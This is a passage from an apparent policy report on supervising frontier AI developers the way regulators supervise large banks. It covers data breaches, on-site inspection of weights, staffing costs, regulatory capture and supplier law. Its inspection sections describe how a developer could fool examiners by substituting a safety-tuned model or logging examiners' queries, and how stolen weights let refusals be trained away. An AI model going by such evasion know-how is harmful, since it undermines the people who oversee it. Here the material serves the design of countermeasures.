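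Reports differ slightly on the scale of the intrusion and when it began. Finextra's *Industry associations highlight cybersecurity risks at US regulatory agencies* reports more than 148,000 messages. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports more than 150,000, from over 100 accounts, and dates the intrusion from June 2023. Sagalow (2025), a reporter for S&P Global, dates it from May 2023. On either date, the intruder had access for more than a year and a half.

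The OCC gave public notice of the breach on 26 February but did not classify it as a major incident or notify Congress until April. Many banks first heard of it from the press. In a news release, the agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" (OCC, 2025).

JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Sagalow adds Bank of America. The OCC's legal powers had not changed, and the banks could still use paper or flash drives, but examiners lost their quickest way to get documents. An AI supervisor with weak security could expect the same reaction from developers, who would also have a much better argument for refusing.

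### Reading the files on the bank's own systems

In June 2025 four trade groups asked the Treasury to let financial firms keep sensitive data on their own systems and have examiners read it there, according to American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses*. A year later the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC accepted part of this request in their *Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach for the Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026).

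Under the new approach, a bank tells examiners which of the requested documents it considers highly sensitive. The agencies' examples are network diagrams, detailed results of attempts to break into the bank's systems, technical details of security weaknesses, and plans for replacing executives. If the examiners agree, they can read the material at the bank, view it remotely on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted version. They can still take a copy if they need one for the record and their superiors approve. The agencies also promise to warn affected banks within 72 hours of establishing that a serious breach has probably occurred and which banks it affects.

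SIFMA, a securities industry group that lobbies for banks, wants to go further. Its *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) proposes extending review on the firm's systems to most kinds of sensitive material, including AI models, their data sources and their validation records, and letting firms withhold some documents. It also suggests giving examiners samples instead of whole data sets, and screenshots instead of spreadsheets.

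These suggestions reduce what a thief could steal from the agency, but some would also have hidden real faults, so the agencies were right to keep the power to take copies. An examiner with JPMorgan's Value at Risk spreadsheet could have clicked on the faulty cell and read the formula, whereas a screenshot would normally have shown only the result.

SIFMA's list of things to withhold is a particular problem for AI because it includes the results of "red-team" exercises, in which a firm's own testers attack its systems. At a bank, those results mostly describe security holes, but at an AI developer they are also some of the best evidence of what a model can be made to do. A supervisor that could not see them would have little reason to examine the developer.

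### What a thief could do with AI material

Stealing a frontier model's weights would do more lasting damage than stealing a file on a bank's credit model. A rival could use the bank's file to learn how it chooses customers, and fraudsters could work out which answers get a loan approved, but the bank can change the model. Someone with a frontier model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals and pass on copies that the developer can't recall.

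The table ranks what an AI supervisor might want, very roughly, from least to most harmful if it leaked.

| Material | Harm if it leaked | Does it need to leave the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Bad publicity; rivals learn what a model can do | Yes |
| Policies, minutes and emails | Loss of business secrets | Usually |
| Access to query a model | Misuse, until the company cuts off the access | No; officials can send queries from their own offices |
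| Logs of use | Permanent exposure of customers' private conversations | Only totals, and samples with names removed |
| Training data and code | Rivals copy years of work; some data may be dangerous in itself | Rarely, and then in excerpts |
| Weights | Permanent loss of control over the model and its dangerous uses | No |

A supervisor could do most of its ordinary work with the material in the first two rows, without holding anything that would be catastrophic if it leaked. But some items are more sensitive than their format suggests and belong lower in the table. An evaluation score is harmless compared with the full transcript of a test in which a model, with its refusals removed, explains how to make a virus more infectious. A ten-page description of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them, so officials should read it on site, as bank examiners can now do with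 network diagrams.

Model weights should stay with the developer because every extra copy is another chance for theft. Suppose a developer and a supervisor each face a 2% chance per year that their copy will be stolen. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, about double the risk without the supervisor's copy. If the supervisor held the weights of five developers, one break-in could expose all five sets. The size of the weights offers little protection, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

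### Inspecting the model on the company's premises

Advocates of continuous supervision propose that officials who need to study a model's internals do so at the company's offices and leave the weights there. Bank examiners worked in a similar way when records were on paper. This would partly answer objections like those trading firms raised to Regulation AT, because the government would have no copy of the weights to lose. The supervisor would also not need to build a data centre capable of running frontier models.

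The weakness is that the company would control the room, the computers and the software. It might load a version of the model with extra safety training that customers never receive. An examiner could check by sending the same requests to the model in the room and to the public product through an ordinary customer account. If the model in the room refuses 450 of 500 borderline requests and the public product refuses 350, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Extra filters on the public product could not explain it, because they should make that product refuse more often. This check fails for unreleased models, where a substitution would matter most.

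For those models, the examiner could use a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The company would record a hash of each model when training ended, and the examiner would compare it with hashes of the copy in the room and the copy the company's researchers use. The examiner has to compute these hashes with trusted software, because a dishonest company could otherwise display the expected code.

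The company's computers could also record every question the examiner asked, which would let its staff prepare the next model for the test. SIFMA's proposal would give banks a milder version of this advantage. Applications hosted by the bank would log what examiners view, so the bank could tell which problem they were pursuing.

A supervisor could avoid this by putting its own locked computer in the company's building, disconnected from outside networks. The company would load the weights, and officials would load their questions and analysis software. Both sides would inspect the results before anything left the room, and the company would keep or destroy the storage drives. A frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, so this would be expensive, and the company's engineers would probably have to help get the model running. This arrangement seems justified for a few important inspections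 each year, while routine queries could go through the company's systems.

Officials will sometimes have to use the company's own analysis tools, which may be poor or may miss problems the company would rather not find. They could first test a tool on an openly available model in which they had secretly planted a fault. If the tool missed the fault, they would know not to rely on it if it found no faults in the company's model.

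Reading material on site also leaves the supervisor with fewer records. The Federal Reserve had its own files when it reviewed Silicon Valley Bank's failure. An examiner at an AI company who had only read documents on a screen would have just notes and memory to rely on if the company later produced a different version. Here too, the examiner could take away a hash of each document, without the document itself, and use it later to show whether the company had changed the text. A hash can't restore a deleted file, though, so the law would have to require the company to keep the originals and penalise it if any went missing.

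## Staff, cost and independence from industry

An agency that supervised a handful of AI developers as closely as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks would cost a small fraction of what those developers spend. Hiring people who understand frontier AI, and keeping them independent of companies that want to employ them, would probably be harder than finding the money.

### How many people supervise a large bank

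*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) estimates the size of supervisory teams in 2014 at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised most of the largest firms, by converting the hours that employees reported into full-time posts. The team dedicated to each firm had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. About nine risk specialists also worked on the average firm, for a total of about 21 people. Advocates of continuous supervision cite teams of 15 to 20 people, which is more than the average dedicated team but slightly less than the total with specialists.

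A senior officer leads each team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board, while a deputy runs the team from day to day. Other members follow the firm's earnings, capital and liquidity, study how its main businesses make money, or cover matters such as pay and governance. The risk specialists answer both to the team's leader and to the head of their own department. Before a reorganisation in 2011, they moved from bank to bank on short projects, and fewer than 5% spent most of their time on a single firm, compared with more than 30% afterwards.

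Few of these people specialised in models. In 2014, 27 of the New York Fed's 262 risk staff worked on model risk, or about two for each of the dozen or so largest firms, even if they examined no smaller firms. If a bank had 1,000 models and a specialist needed four weeks to examine each one properly, two specialists could examine about 23 a year and would need more than 40 years to finish. This is why examiners examine only a sample of models and rely so heavily on the bank's own validators.

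The OCC has larger teams. In March 2018 it had about 720 examiners for 20 large banks, or about 36 per bank, according to *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 17% of the OCC's large-bank staff had no fixed bank and worked wherever they were needed.

### What supervision costs and who pays

The Federal Reserve spent about $2.17 billion on supervision and regulation in 2024. Its 12 regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the examiners, spent $1.73 billion of this, and its Board in Washington spent the rest. The total covers work on both small and large banks, and includes writing rules as well as examining banks.

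The Federal Reserve charges large financial companies annual fees for their supervision, which totaled $777.7 million in 2024. It passes all of this money to the Treasury, so its supervisors gain nothing by pleasing the companies that pay. The OCC, by contrast, gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises. A national bank that dislikes its treatment can switch to a state charter and pay its fees to a state regulator instead. GAO lists this kind of funding as a possible threat to a supervisor's independence.

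An AI supervisor could also charge the industry, but it would have very few companies to charge. If five developers shared the bill equally, the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one of them closed or merged with another. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by sending its fees to the Treasury, which it can afford to do because it has its own income, mostly interest on the bonds it owns. An AI agency without such income would have to ask Congress for money every year, and developers could lobby Congress to refuse. It might be better to let the agency keep the fees and to fix the total by statute, so that the remaining developers would make up the difference if one left.

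A supervisor funded outside the annual budget process can still be cut by its own leaders. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told staff that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30%, from nearly 500 authorised positions to roughly 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). She hoped to achieve most of this through retirements, ordinary turnover and voluntary buyouts. The Federal Reserve as a whole was planning a cut of only 10%, according to Banking Dive.

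The 30% applies to the division in Washington, not to the much larger group of examiners at the Reserve Banks. So far the division's budget has fallen much less than its planned headcount. The White House (2026) put the division's spending at $146 million for 2026, compared with $152 million for 2025. Much of the difference may be because departures are spread over the year and paying people to leave adds to spending.

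Bowman presented the reorganisation as a way to make the division more efficient, but former regulators warned that it could make it less so, according to Central Banking's *Bowman’s Fed may limp on by after staff cuts*. At Silicon Valley Bank, the need for agreement between San Francisco and Washington helped to delay a downgrade. A smaller head office might interfere less, but it might also take longer to answer. Tarullo expects supervision to fail when an agency's leaders cut its resources dramatically, and the same could happen to an AI supervisor after a change of government. A statute could set a minimum number of examiners per developer, but it could not guarantee that the agency hired good ones.

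### The burden on banks

Agency budgets do not include what banks spend on being supervised. Banks have to find documents, prepare staff for interviews, answer findings, fill in the data forms for the stress tests and employ validators. If the bank with 1,000 models in the earlier example fully validates a quarter of them each year, and each validation takes one person 12 weeks, the work comes to 3,000 weeks a year, or about 65 full-time people. That is more than twice the number of model-risk staff the New York Fed had for all its firms. Supervision does not cause all of this expense, because a bank that uses a model to make loans has its own reasons to check it.

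Banks mainly complain that examiners waste this effort on minor procedural faults. A validator who spends a week adding missing version numbers to old files has a week less to test models. The current leaders of the Federal Reserve largely agree. Besides narrowing the grounds for findings, they have promised to reduce duplicated examinations, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Reports on Banking Sector Developments*.

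The traditional reply is that supervisors look at process because the bank is responsible for finding and managing its own risks. Eisenbach and colleagues describe this division of labour as a central theme of the Federal Reserve's strategy. A team of 21 could not manage any other, and the files are the obvious place to check whether the bank's validators are competent.

But supervisors had seen the danger of taking this too far. The New York Fed reorganised in 2011 partly to stop treating a bank's risk controls as ends in themselves and to ask how they served its business. An examiner who knows that a bank earns most of its new profit from one kind of loan can tell which missing validation reports matter.

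An AI supervisor could avoid some of this trouble by stating what it would use each required record for. A dated log of changes to safety tests has an obvious use, but it is harder to think of one for a 200-page narrative in a prescribed format. Developers would still complain, and sometimes they would be right, because a supervisor new to the subject would not know at first which records are useful.

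### Bringing in experts the supervisor lacks

The New York Fed's risk departments solved part of the expertise problem by sharing specialists. A specialist in one kind of trading could advise several teams, and specialists who stayed with one bank met regularly with colleagues assigned to others. However, few agencies can employ an expert in every subject, and some subjects come up too rarely to justify a permanent post.

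British law offers another way to get such experts. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report on a subject of their choosing from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The firm may nominate the expert for the regulator's approval, or the regulator can appoint one itself, and the firm pays in both cases. The regulator gets a specialist for a few months without recruiting one or paying from its own budget.

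This could suit AI very well. Suppose a supervisor doubted a developer's tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, but its own staff weren't equipped to check them. It could order a review by two virologists and four machine-learning engineers. If each cost $500,000 a year, three months of their work would cost $750,000, which the developer would pay.

An expert whom the developer chooses and pays may soften the report in the hope of more work from the same client. Appointment by the regulator reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an outside testing company might have only five or six possible large clients in the industry and would have strong reason not to offend any of them. The regulator could bar experts from accepting other work from the developer for a year or two. It would also have to extend its secrecy rules to them and keep enough expertise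 of its own to recognise a poor report.

### How supervisors come to favour the firms they supervise

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry's interests at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery. Banks can pay much more than agencies, and an examiner who hopes for a job at a bank may hesitate to anger its managers. GAO calls the movement of staff between agencies and banks the "revolving door".

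A shared outlook weakens independence more slowly. Examiners spend years talking to the same bankers, rely on them for explanations and may come to like them. They may then start to accept the bank's view of what is normal, and even an honest examiner may fail to ask why a risk model suddenly gives a lower figure. The supervisor's dependence on the bank for technical knowledge makes this change in outlook harder to notice.

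GAO found that 610 employees left the OCC from 2015 to 2017 for reasons other than retirement, and that 86 departing employees reported that they were joining a bank, savings association or holding company. Of these 86, 59 had heard about the new job through personal connections or from bank officials who approached them, and the other 27 had found it online. These figures show that banks were often in contact with examiners about jobs while those examiners still worked for the government. They do not show that any examiner was lenient with a future employer, and a bank may hire a former examiner simply because he or she is good at the work.

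GAO also found that the OCC kept poor records of the decisions that a captured examiner might distort. Teams did not have to record their internal debates about whether to issue a finding, and they had to delete drafts of important documents. If an examiner proposed a matter requiring attention and a manager removed it, outsiders might never find out. When the OCC assessed its own risk of capture, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated between banks.

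The OCC accepted one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three, but GAO now counts seven of the nine as implemented. Since 2022 examiners have had to record why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter to the bank. An AI supervisor should adopt this rule from its first day, because it adds almost no work and gives later investigators a record to start from.

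### Rotation, job bans and outside review

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists several remedies for capture:

- moving supervisors to a different firm at least every five years
- doing work away from the firm's offices where possible
- making supervisors wait several years before joining a firm they supervised
- examining one subject across several firms
- giving more than one agency responsibility for the same firm
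- having other organisations review the supervisor's work
- hiring people with different views, and appointing someone to argue the opposite case

The American agencies have tried most of these, with mixed results. Rotation is the most common. The New York Fed applies the five-year limit to everyone on its dedicated teams, but team leaders have moved after about 2.3 years on average. The OCC moves its chief examiner at each large bank every five years. The leaders of the smaller teams under the chief examiner can stay for ten, and a change of subject counts as a move, so one person could lead a bank's credit team for ten years and then its asset management team for another ten without breaking the rule.

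Frequent moves also have a drawback, because an examiner who needs a year to understand a bank and leaves after 2.3 years spends nearly half of the posting learning. Rotation may do less harm at AI developers, where the technology changes so fast that old knowledge loses value anyway. But there would be only a few developers to rotate among, so an examiner might have worked on all of them after a decade.

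The American job bans are narrow. The senior examiner of a large bank cannot accept pay from that bank for one year after leaving the OCC. The highest-paid officials cannot lobby the agency for a year, but they can join a bank immediately. Most other examiners can go straight to work for a bank they have just examined, although the OCC is supposed to review their recent work on it before they leave. Such a review depends on an agency knowing where its staff are going, and Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020) describes a later GAO finding that the FDIC had no process for asking them.

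Agencies have also disagreed about whether examiners should sit in the bank's offices. The New York Fed has stopped placing its teams there. The OCC planned to move its examiners out too, until Joseph Otting, then Comptroller, cancelled the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

Outside review has a disappointing record. In 2013 the OCC commissioned a group of international experts to review how it supervised large banks, and by the end of 2016 it reported having addressed all their recommendations. GAO still found the gaps in its records two years later. The OCC's internal reviewers had been telling its large-bank division to follow the agency's documentation standards since 2013, and were still doing so in 2018. Reviewers can find the same fault repeatedly without the power to get it fixed, a problem that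 effective challenge was supposed to solve inside banks.

Cross-firm reviews look more promising. An examiner who is used to one bank's assumptions will notice them again when other banks assume something different. Preparation for a review of several banks drew attention to the weak assumptions in Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity test, but this is only one case, and it came too late to help. GAO based its advice on capture largely on economic theory about collusion and on general standards for government agencies. These give good reasons to expect the remedies to help, but they do not measure by how much.

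None of these measures would remove the caution that Tarullo attributes to agencies' own checklists, because an examiner who favours no one can still neglect a danger that is not on the list.

### What supervising AI developers might cost

A rough cost estimate multiplies the number of developers by the staff needed for each and by the cost per person. The Federal Reserve's figures give a starting point for the cost per person. Its Reserve Banks spent about $281,000 per employee in 2024, including buildings and software, and the Board's supervision division spent $280,000 per authorised post. The Board's total spending on supervision, including shared services such as computing and legal advice, was $878,000 per post in that division. This figure overstates the cost per person because it includes the pay of staff in other divisions, but it is a useful upper limit.

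An AI supervisor would also need computing power for its tests. At the $200 per run assumed earlier for a day-long software task, a test of 30,000 runs would cost $6 million. The table combines these figures under three sets of assumptions. The staff numbers include specialists who would cover several developers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers supervised | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Staff per developer | 21 | 40 | 60 |
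| Total staff | 63 | 200 | 600 |
| Yearly cost per person | $280,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Staff cost | $18 million | $100 million | $540 million |
| Large tests per developer each year | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Cost of tests | $18 million | $120 million | $600 million |
| **Total** | **$36 million** | **$220 million** | **$1.14 billion** |
| Share of spending, at $1 billion per developer | 1.2% | 4.4% | 11.4% |
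| Share of spending, at $20 billion per developer | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.57% |

The first of the two spending levels is the threshold at which Ball and Ramakrishnan would start regulating a company. The high estimate would be painful for a company that only just met that threshold, so a sensible fee would rise with a developer's size. For a developer that spends $20 billion a year, even the high estimate is well under 1% of spending. The middle estimate is about a tenth of what the Federal Reserve spends on supervision.

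Large tests cost more than staff in the middle and high cases. The supervisor could reduce its own costs by requiring developers to run some tests on their own machines while officials watched, though this would shift the cost to the developers. It could also start with a few hundred cheap runs and pay for a large test only if those runs showed something unusual.

These totals leave out secure computers for inspecting weights and the developers' own staff, who would have to answer questions and keep records. If each developer needed equipment costing $50 million that lasted five years, the middle total would rise by $50 million a year. That would be a large increase for the agency but would barely change the comparison with the developers' spending.

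### Why people may run short before money does

Suppose 50 of the 200 staff in the middle case need to understand frontier model training well enough to notice when a developer's explanation makes no sense. Most people with this knowledge work for the companies the agency would examine. If the agency had to pay each of the 50 an extra $1 million a year to compete, the total would rise from $220 million to $270 million, which an industry fee could easily cover.

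The rules on public pay are more likely to be the obstacle. Congress lets the banking agencies set salaries outside the ordinary civil-service scale, and an AI agency would need at least the same freedom. Even then, few legislators would want to defend paying an official several times the president's salary.

*Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes avoiding the limits through a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's oversight. It could pay market wages. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and developers could lend staff to the committees that write the audit rules. The paper acknowledges the risk of capture but argues that every regulatory scheme faces it, and that companies already influence policy through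 lobbying the public cannot see.

Congress could solve the pay problem without giving developers seats on the board of the body that examines them, by exempting a government agency from the salary limits and funding it from industry fees. Borrowing developers' staff also creates a problem besides conflicts of interest, because people from the same few companies may share beliefs that none of them thinks to question, for example that a delay at a careful developer only helps a careless one.

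Job bans make recruitment even harder. An American bank examiner can avoid the one-year ban by joining a different bank. In frontier AI, joining a rival could be worse than joining the company the examiner supervised, because the examiner would know a competitor's secrets. A useful ban would therefore have to cover every frontier developer, and a specialist might refuse a government job that closed off the whole industry afterwards.

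The agency could pay people while they wait. If its 50 specialists stayed for two and a half years on average, about 20 would leave each year, and paying each of them a year's salary of $300,000 would cost $6 million a year. This seems like good value. The agency would still have to find 20 qualified replacements every year, and raising the fee would not solve that. It could hire some software engineers and scientists who had never worked for a developer and train them itself, but for the first few years the companies would know much more than their examiners.

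## Examining AI companies as suppliers to banks

Bank supervisors already have examiners, budgets and a law that lets them inspect work a bank sends to an outside company. Since banks now buy AI models, that law might let supervisors examine a frontier AI developer without creating a new agency. But it covers only the service the bank buys, which is a small part of what a developer does.

### The services that bring a supplier within examination

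Small American banks began setting up joint companies to process checks in the late 1950s, and Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962 so that supervisors could examine this work. At first, a bank could outsource it only if both the bank and its supplier assured the supervisor that officials could examine it. In 1978 Congress dropped the assurances and instead required the bank to notify the supervisor. Heidi Richards, who managed the Federal Reserve's program for supervising bank technology in the late 1990s, traces this history in *Time to Admit the Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*.

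Under the current text of 12 U.S.C. § 1867(c), when a bank has another company perform a covered service, the bank's supervisor can examine that performance "to the same extent" as if the bank did the work on its own premises. The bank must notify the supervisor within 30 days of signing the contract or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

The Act covers only the services it authorises. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Privacy vs. Bank Secrecy* lists sorting checks, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work among them. The Act also includes any service, apart from taking deposits, that the Federal Reserve had allowed bank holding companies to perform by 11 November 1999, as PolicyRisk's *Title 12* explains. Those services included processing financial data. The agencies read the duty to notify to cover internet and mobile banking, according to the American Bankers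 Association's *Bank Service Company Act*. The law firm Shearman's *Fintechs May Be Subject to the Bank Service Company Act* adds cloud providers and large payment platforms, and warns that a supplier may not know a bank has reported it.

### Does a general-purpose AI model count?

The answer probably depends on what the bank uses the model for, not on how capable or dangerous the model is. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced AI agents for financial firms that help with underwriting and compliance work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Races OpenAI to Capture the Banking's Services Core*. An agent that adds up an applicant's income from bank statements does what a bookkeeper would have done in 1962, so it fits the list fairly well. The case is much weaker if the bank's marketing department uses the same model to write advertisements.

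Whether the Act covers a developer also depends on how the bank gets the model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and the bank sends it requests, the developer is performing a service. If the bank buys access through a cloud company, the developer is a subcontractor. The Act may still cover it, because the Act applies to services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise". But if the bank downloads the model's weights and runs them itself, the developer performs no service that could be examined.

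This gap particularly affects Chinese models, since many of the best ones have downloadable weights. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI. A bank has to answer, but the Act would not help officials question the company that trained the model.

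The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), a report by four trade groups, identifies uncertainty about which suppliers the Act covers as an obstacle to using it. The report followed a meeting of banks, current and former regulators, and technology companies including Anthropic. The groups expect AI developers to become critical suppliers to banks. If the agencies conclude that their powers are inadequate, the groups want them to tell Congress plainly.

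On 11 September the agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers and issued a statement on supervising "core providers" to community banks (OCC, *2026 Bulletins*, 2026). Core providers run the software that keeps a bank's accounts. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the agencies' complaint that some core providers give banks little transparency. Banks make the same complaint about AI developers, but developers do not keep banks' accounts, so the statement does not settle how regulators will treat developers.

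### How far examiners could go inside a developer

An examiner could make the ambitious argument that the Act entitles examiners to ask an AI developer for its training data. The Act lets them examine a supplier's performance as if the bank had done the work itself, and if a bank had trained a model, they could ask for the training data. The developer would reply that the bank bought answers to its requests, and that the training took place earlier, for all the developer's customers.

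The examiner would have the strongest claim to material closely tied to the bank's use, such as the developer's tests of whether the model treats loan applicants equally. The developer's reply seems stronger for data on virology or for the weights themselves. No reading of the Act seems to cover a model that the developer uses only for its own research, because no bank receives a service from it. Richards recalls that suppliers sometimes objected to examination but, as far as she knows, none brought a formal challenge.

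The agencies have made modest use of the Act. Examinations came to cover more than 200 technology suppliers, with a special program for the largest, usually 12 to 20 companies. Richards estimates that about 600 of the roughly 10,000 federal bank examiners specialise in technology. She recalls, with only slight exaggeration, that some examiners with dated skills visited global technology companies every few years and told them how often to change their passwords.

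Public enforcement is rare. Richards found two written agreements, one with First Data over its preparations for the year 2000 and one with the software company Jack Henry over its disaster recovery plans. The Act applies the banks' enforcement statute to service companies that banks own, but has no such provision for independent suppliers, so it is unclear whether an agency could use the Act to fine an AI developer or order it to change a product. The trade groups say it is also unclear whether examiners could send a supplier a matter requiring attention.

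Examination reports are also slow to arrive. The FDIC's inspector general found in 2023 that they could take up to six months to reach the supplier's client banks, and were often useless by then. An AI developer might have replaced the model in that time. In late 2025 the OCC asked whether it should share parts of these reports with more banks, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Sharing them would help a bank choose a supplier, though suppliers might advertise a good report as government approval.

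Richards concludes that the agencies lack the expertise to supervise sophisticated technology companies and should use the Act for narrow purposes. Her preferred example is a 2021 rule on computer security incidents. Under the rule, a supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible if an incident disrupts a covered service for four hours or more, and a bank must report a serious incident to its supervisor within 36 hours. Cunningham (2024), in *The Limits of the Bank Service Company Act*, wants Congress to revise the Act's scope and enforcement powers, but thinks the agencies could already be more open about which services and suppliers they examine.

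The trade groups think most of the obstacles are a matter of priorities. More than 4,000 banking organisations have to investigate their suppliers with far less bargaining power than a federal agency, and only a handful of companies develop the models they depend on. One good examination could replace thousands of similar questionnaires. The groups are asking the government to take over work that their members now pay for, but the duplication is real. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association also wants regulators to examine more suppliers. Banks that usually complain about examiners may therefore support compelled access to AI developers.

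Credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, are outside this system because their federal regulator has no power to examine technology suppliers. GAO noted that Congress had still not granted that power by February 2025.

### European and British oversight of critical suppliers

The European Union and the United Kingdom choose which suppliers to oversee by their importance to the financial system, so regulators don't have to settle whether a language model does bookkeeping. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, European authorities designate a technology company as critical if many financial firms rely on it and could not easily replace it. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it.

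| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a supplier in | It performs a covered service for a bank | European authorities designate it as critical | The Treasury designates it as critical |
| What officials can do | Examine the service as if the bank performed it | Demand information, inspect premises, make recommendations | Set rules, demand information, give directions |
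| Pressure on the supplier | Unclear for independent suppliers | Daily fines for refusing information; banks may have to stop using it | Public censure; limits on serving financial firms |
| Suppliers covered | More than 200 examined over time | 19 on the first list, November 2025 | None by January 2026 |

In Europe, a supplier that refuses to provide information can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the fine would be at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. But a supplier can decline to follow regulators' recommendations if it explains why. National authorities can then tell banks to stop using the service, which would also hurt banks that have no replacement.

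The first European list included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Google trains frontier models, so the regime already covers part of one frontier developer. British regulators had their rules ready by January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any companies. A parliamentary committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers that the financial sector depends on.

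DORA also requires banks' contracts for important services to include rights of access and audit. A European bank can therefore tell an AI developer that the bank is not allowed to sign without those rights, whereas an American bank has to negotiate for them. Participants in the American trade groups' meeting still preferred their own guidance, because they thought DORA gave banks too much responsibility for subcontractors.

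Both regimes are mainly about keeping services secure and running. An official could use DORA to ask how a developer would restore a failed service or protect a bank's data, but using DORA to ask whether the developer's next model can help someone make a biological weapon would be hard to justify.

### What a bank can find out for itself

The April guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, allows for a supplier withholding its code, data or methodology but still calls for the bank to understand the product. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the bank should monitor the model, record any changes the bank makes for its own use, and have the model validated by its own staff or outsiders. But SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, the products about which suppliers have the most to withhold. For those, banks rely mainly on the agencies'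 2023 guidance on suppliers in general.

A bank can usually get a contract, security certificates and outside audit reports from a supplier, and it also asks about the supplier's finances, legal compliance and handling of incidents. But banks told the trade groups that large suppliers often refuse to provide development records, test results or performance data. A bank has little leverage over a supplier it can't easily replace. Even a cooperative developer may be unable to explain its model in the detail a bank wants.

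The guidance gives banks some leverage, because they can show a reluctant supplier the passage that tells banks to ask a question. One participant in the meeting cited the exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 as a change that weakens that leverage. The exclusion was meant to spare banks an ill-fitting framework, but it may also have made it slightly harder for them to question AI developers.

A bank can always test the product on its own work. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to read income figures from payslips. It tests the model on 2,000 payslips for which it knows the right answers, and the model gets 30 wrong, or 1.5%. In March the developer updates the model, the bank repeats the test, and the model gets 74 wrong, or 3.7%. The increase is far too large to be chance. The bank can return to the old version or have staff check every figure, but it does not know what the developer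 changed.

An examiner can read both sets of results and ask why the bank did or did not act. The results are good evidence about payslips but provide no evidence about abilities the bank has no reason to test. The trade groups want examiners to give more weight to this kind of monitoring, and to what they call "circuit breakers", such as the ability to isolate a failing system or switch to another supplier. They also argue that examiners should not criticise a bank for lacking information that no supplier will sell. That seems fair, provided the bank then limits how it uses a model it can't investigate.

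### What examiners now ask about generative AI

Sources told Reuters in June 2026 that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to have banks map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening (*Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, carried by The Daily Record). The sources said examiners also asked who had authority to shut a system down and whether a tool could infer data it was not supposed to see. They also asked about subcontractors and how the bank would leave a supplier after a safety breach. Officials were mostly gathering information and had not restricted particular uses.

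By October they were also asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand and colleagues. Meanwhile, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious AI incident.

State supervisors published their own guide in September. Pape describes it as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Because states help supervise most American banks, the guide could bring these questions to small lenders that rarely see a federal technology specialist.

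The most detailed document is the OCC's 16-part November framework on "super intelligence", or AI. According to a footnote, it applies more to generative and agentic systems than to other AI, so the OCC has partly filled the gap it helped create in April. An AI system helped prepare the text, which a person then edited and approved.

The framework treats the older model risk principles as potentially useful for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may decide how often to check a system, and how independent the checkers should be, based on how much harm a failure could cause and how quickly the system changes. The bank may also consider that the system can answer the same question differently each time, or that an outside supplier keeps updating it. For the bank with the payslips, this would be a reason to retest after every update, since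 a yearly validation in January would not have caught the new errors until the following year.

The framework groups suppliers with testing, documentation and internal audit as ways for a bank to show that its controls still work. The OCC's approach to suppliers therefore concerns what the bank can demonstrate, and it gives examiners no new access to the supplier. The amount of testing can depend on how important the system is to the bank. Monitoring can cover rare failures that would cause serious harm as well as average performance, though a bank would have the same difficulty as any other tester in getting enough evidence about rare events.

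As for documentation, a bank may record the following before it uses a system and again after any important change:

- what the system is and is not supposed to do
- who or what can start it
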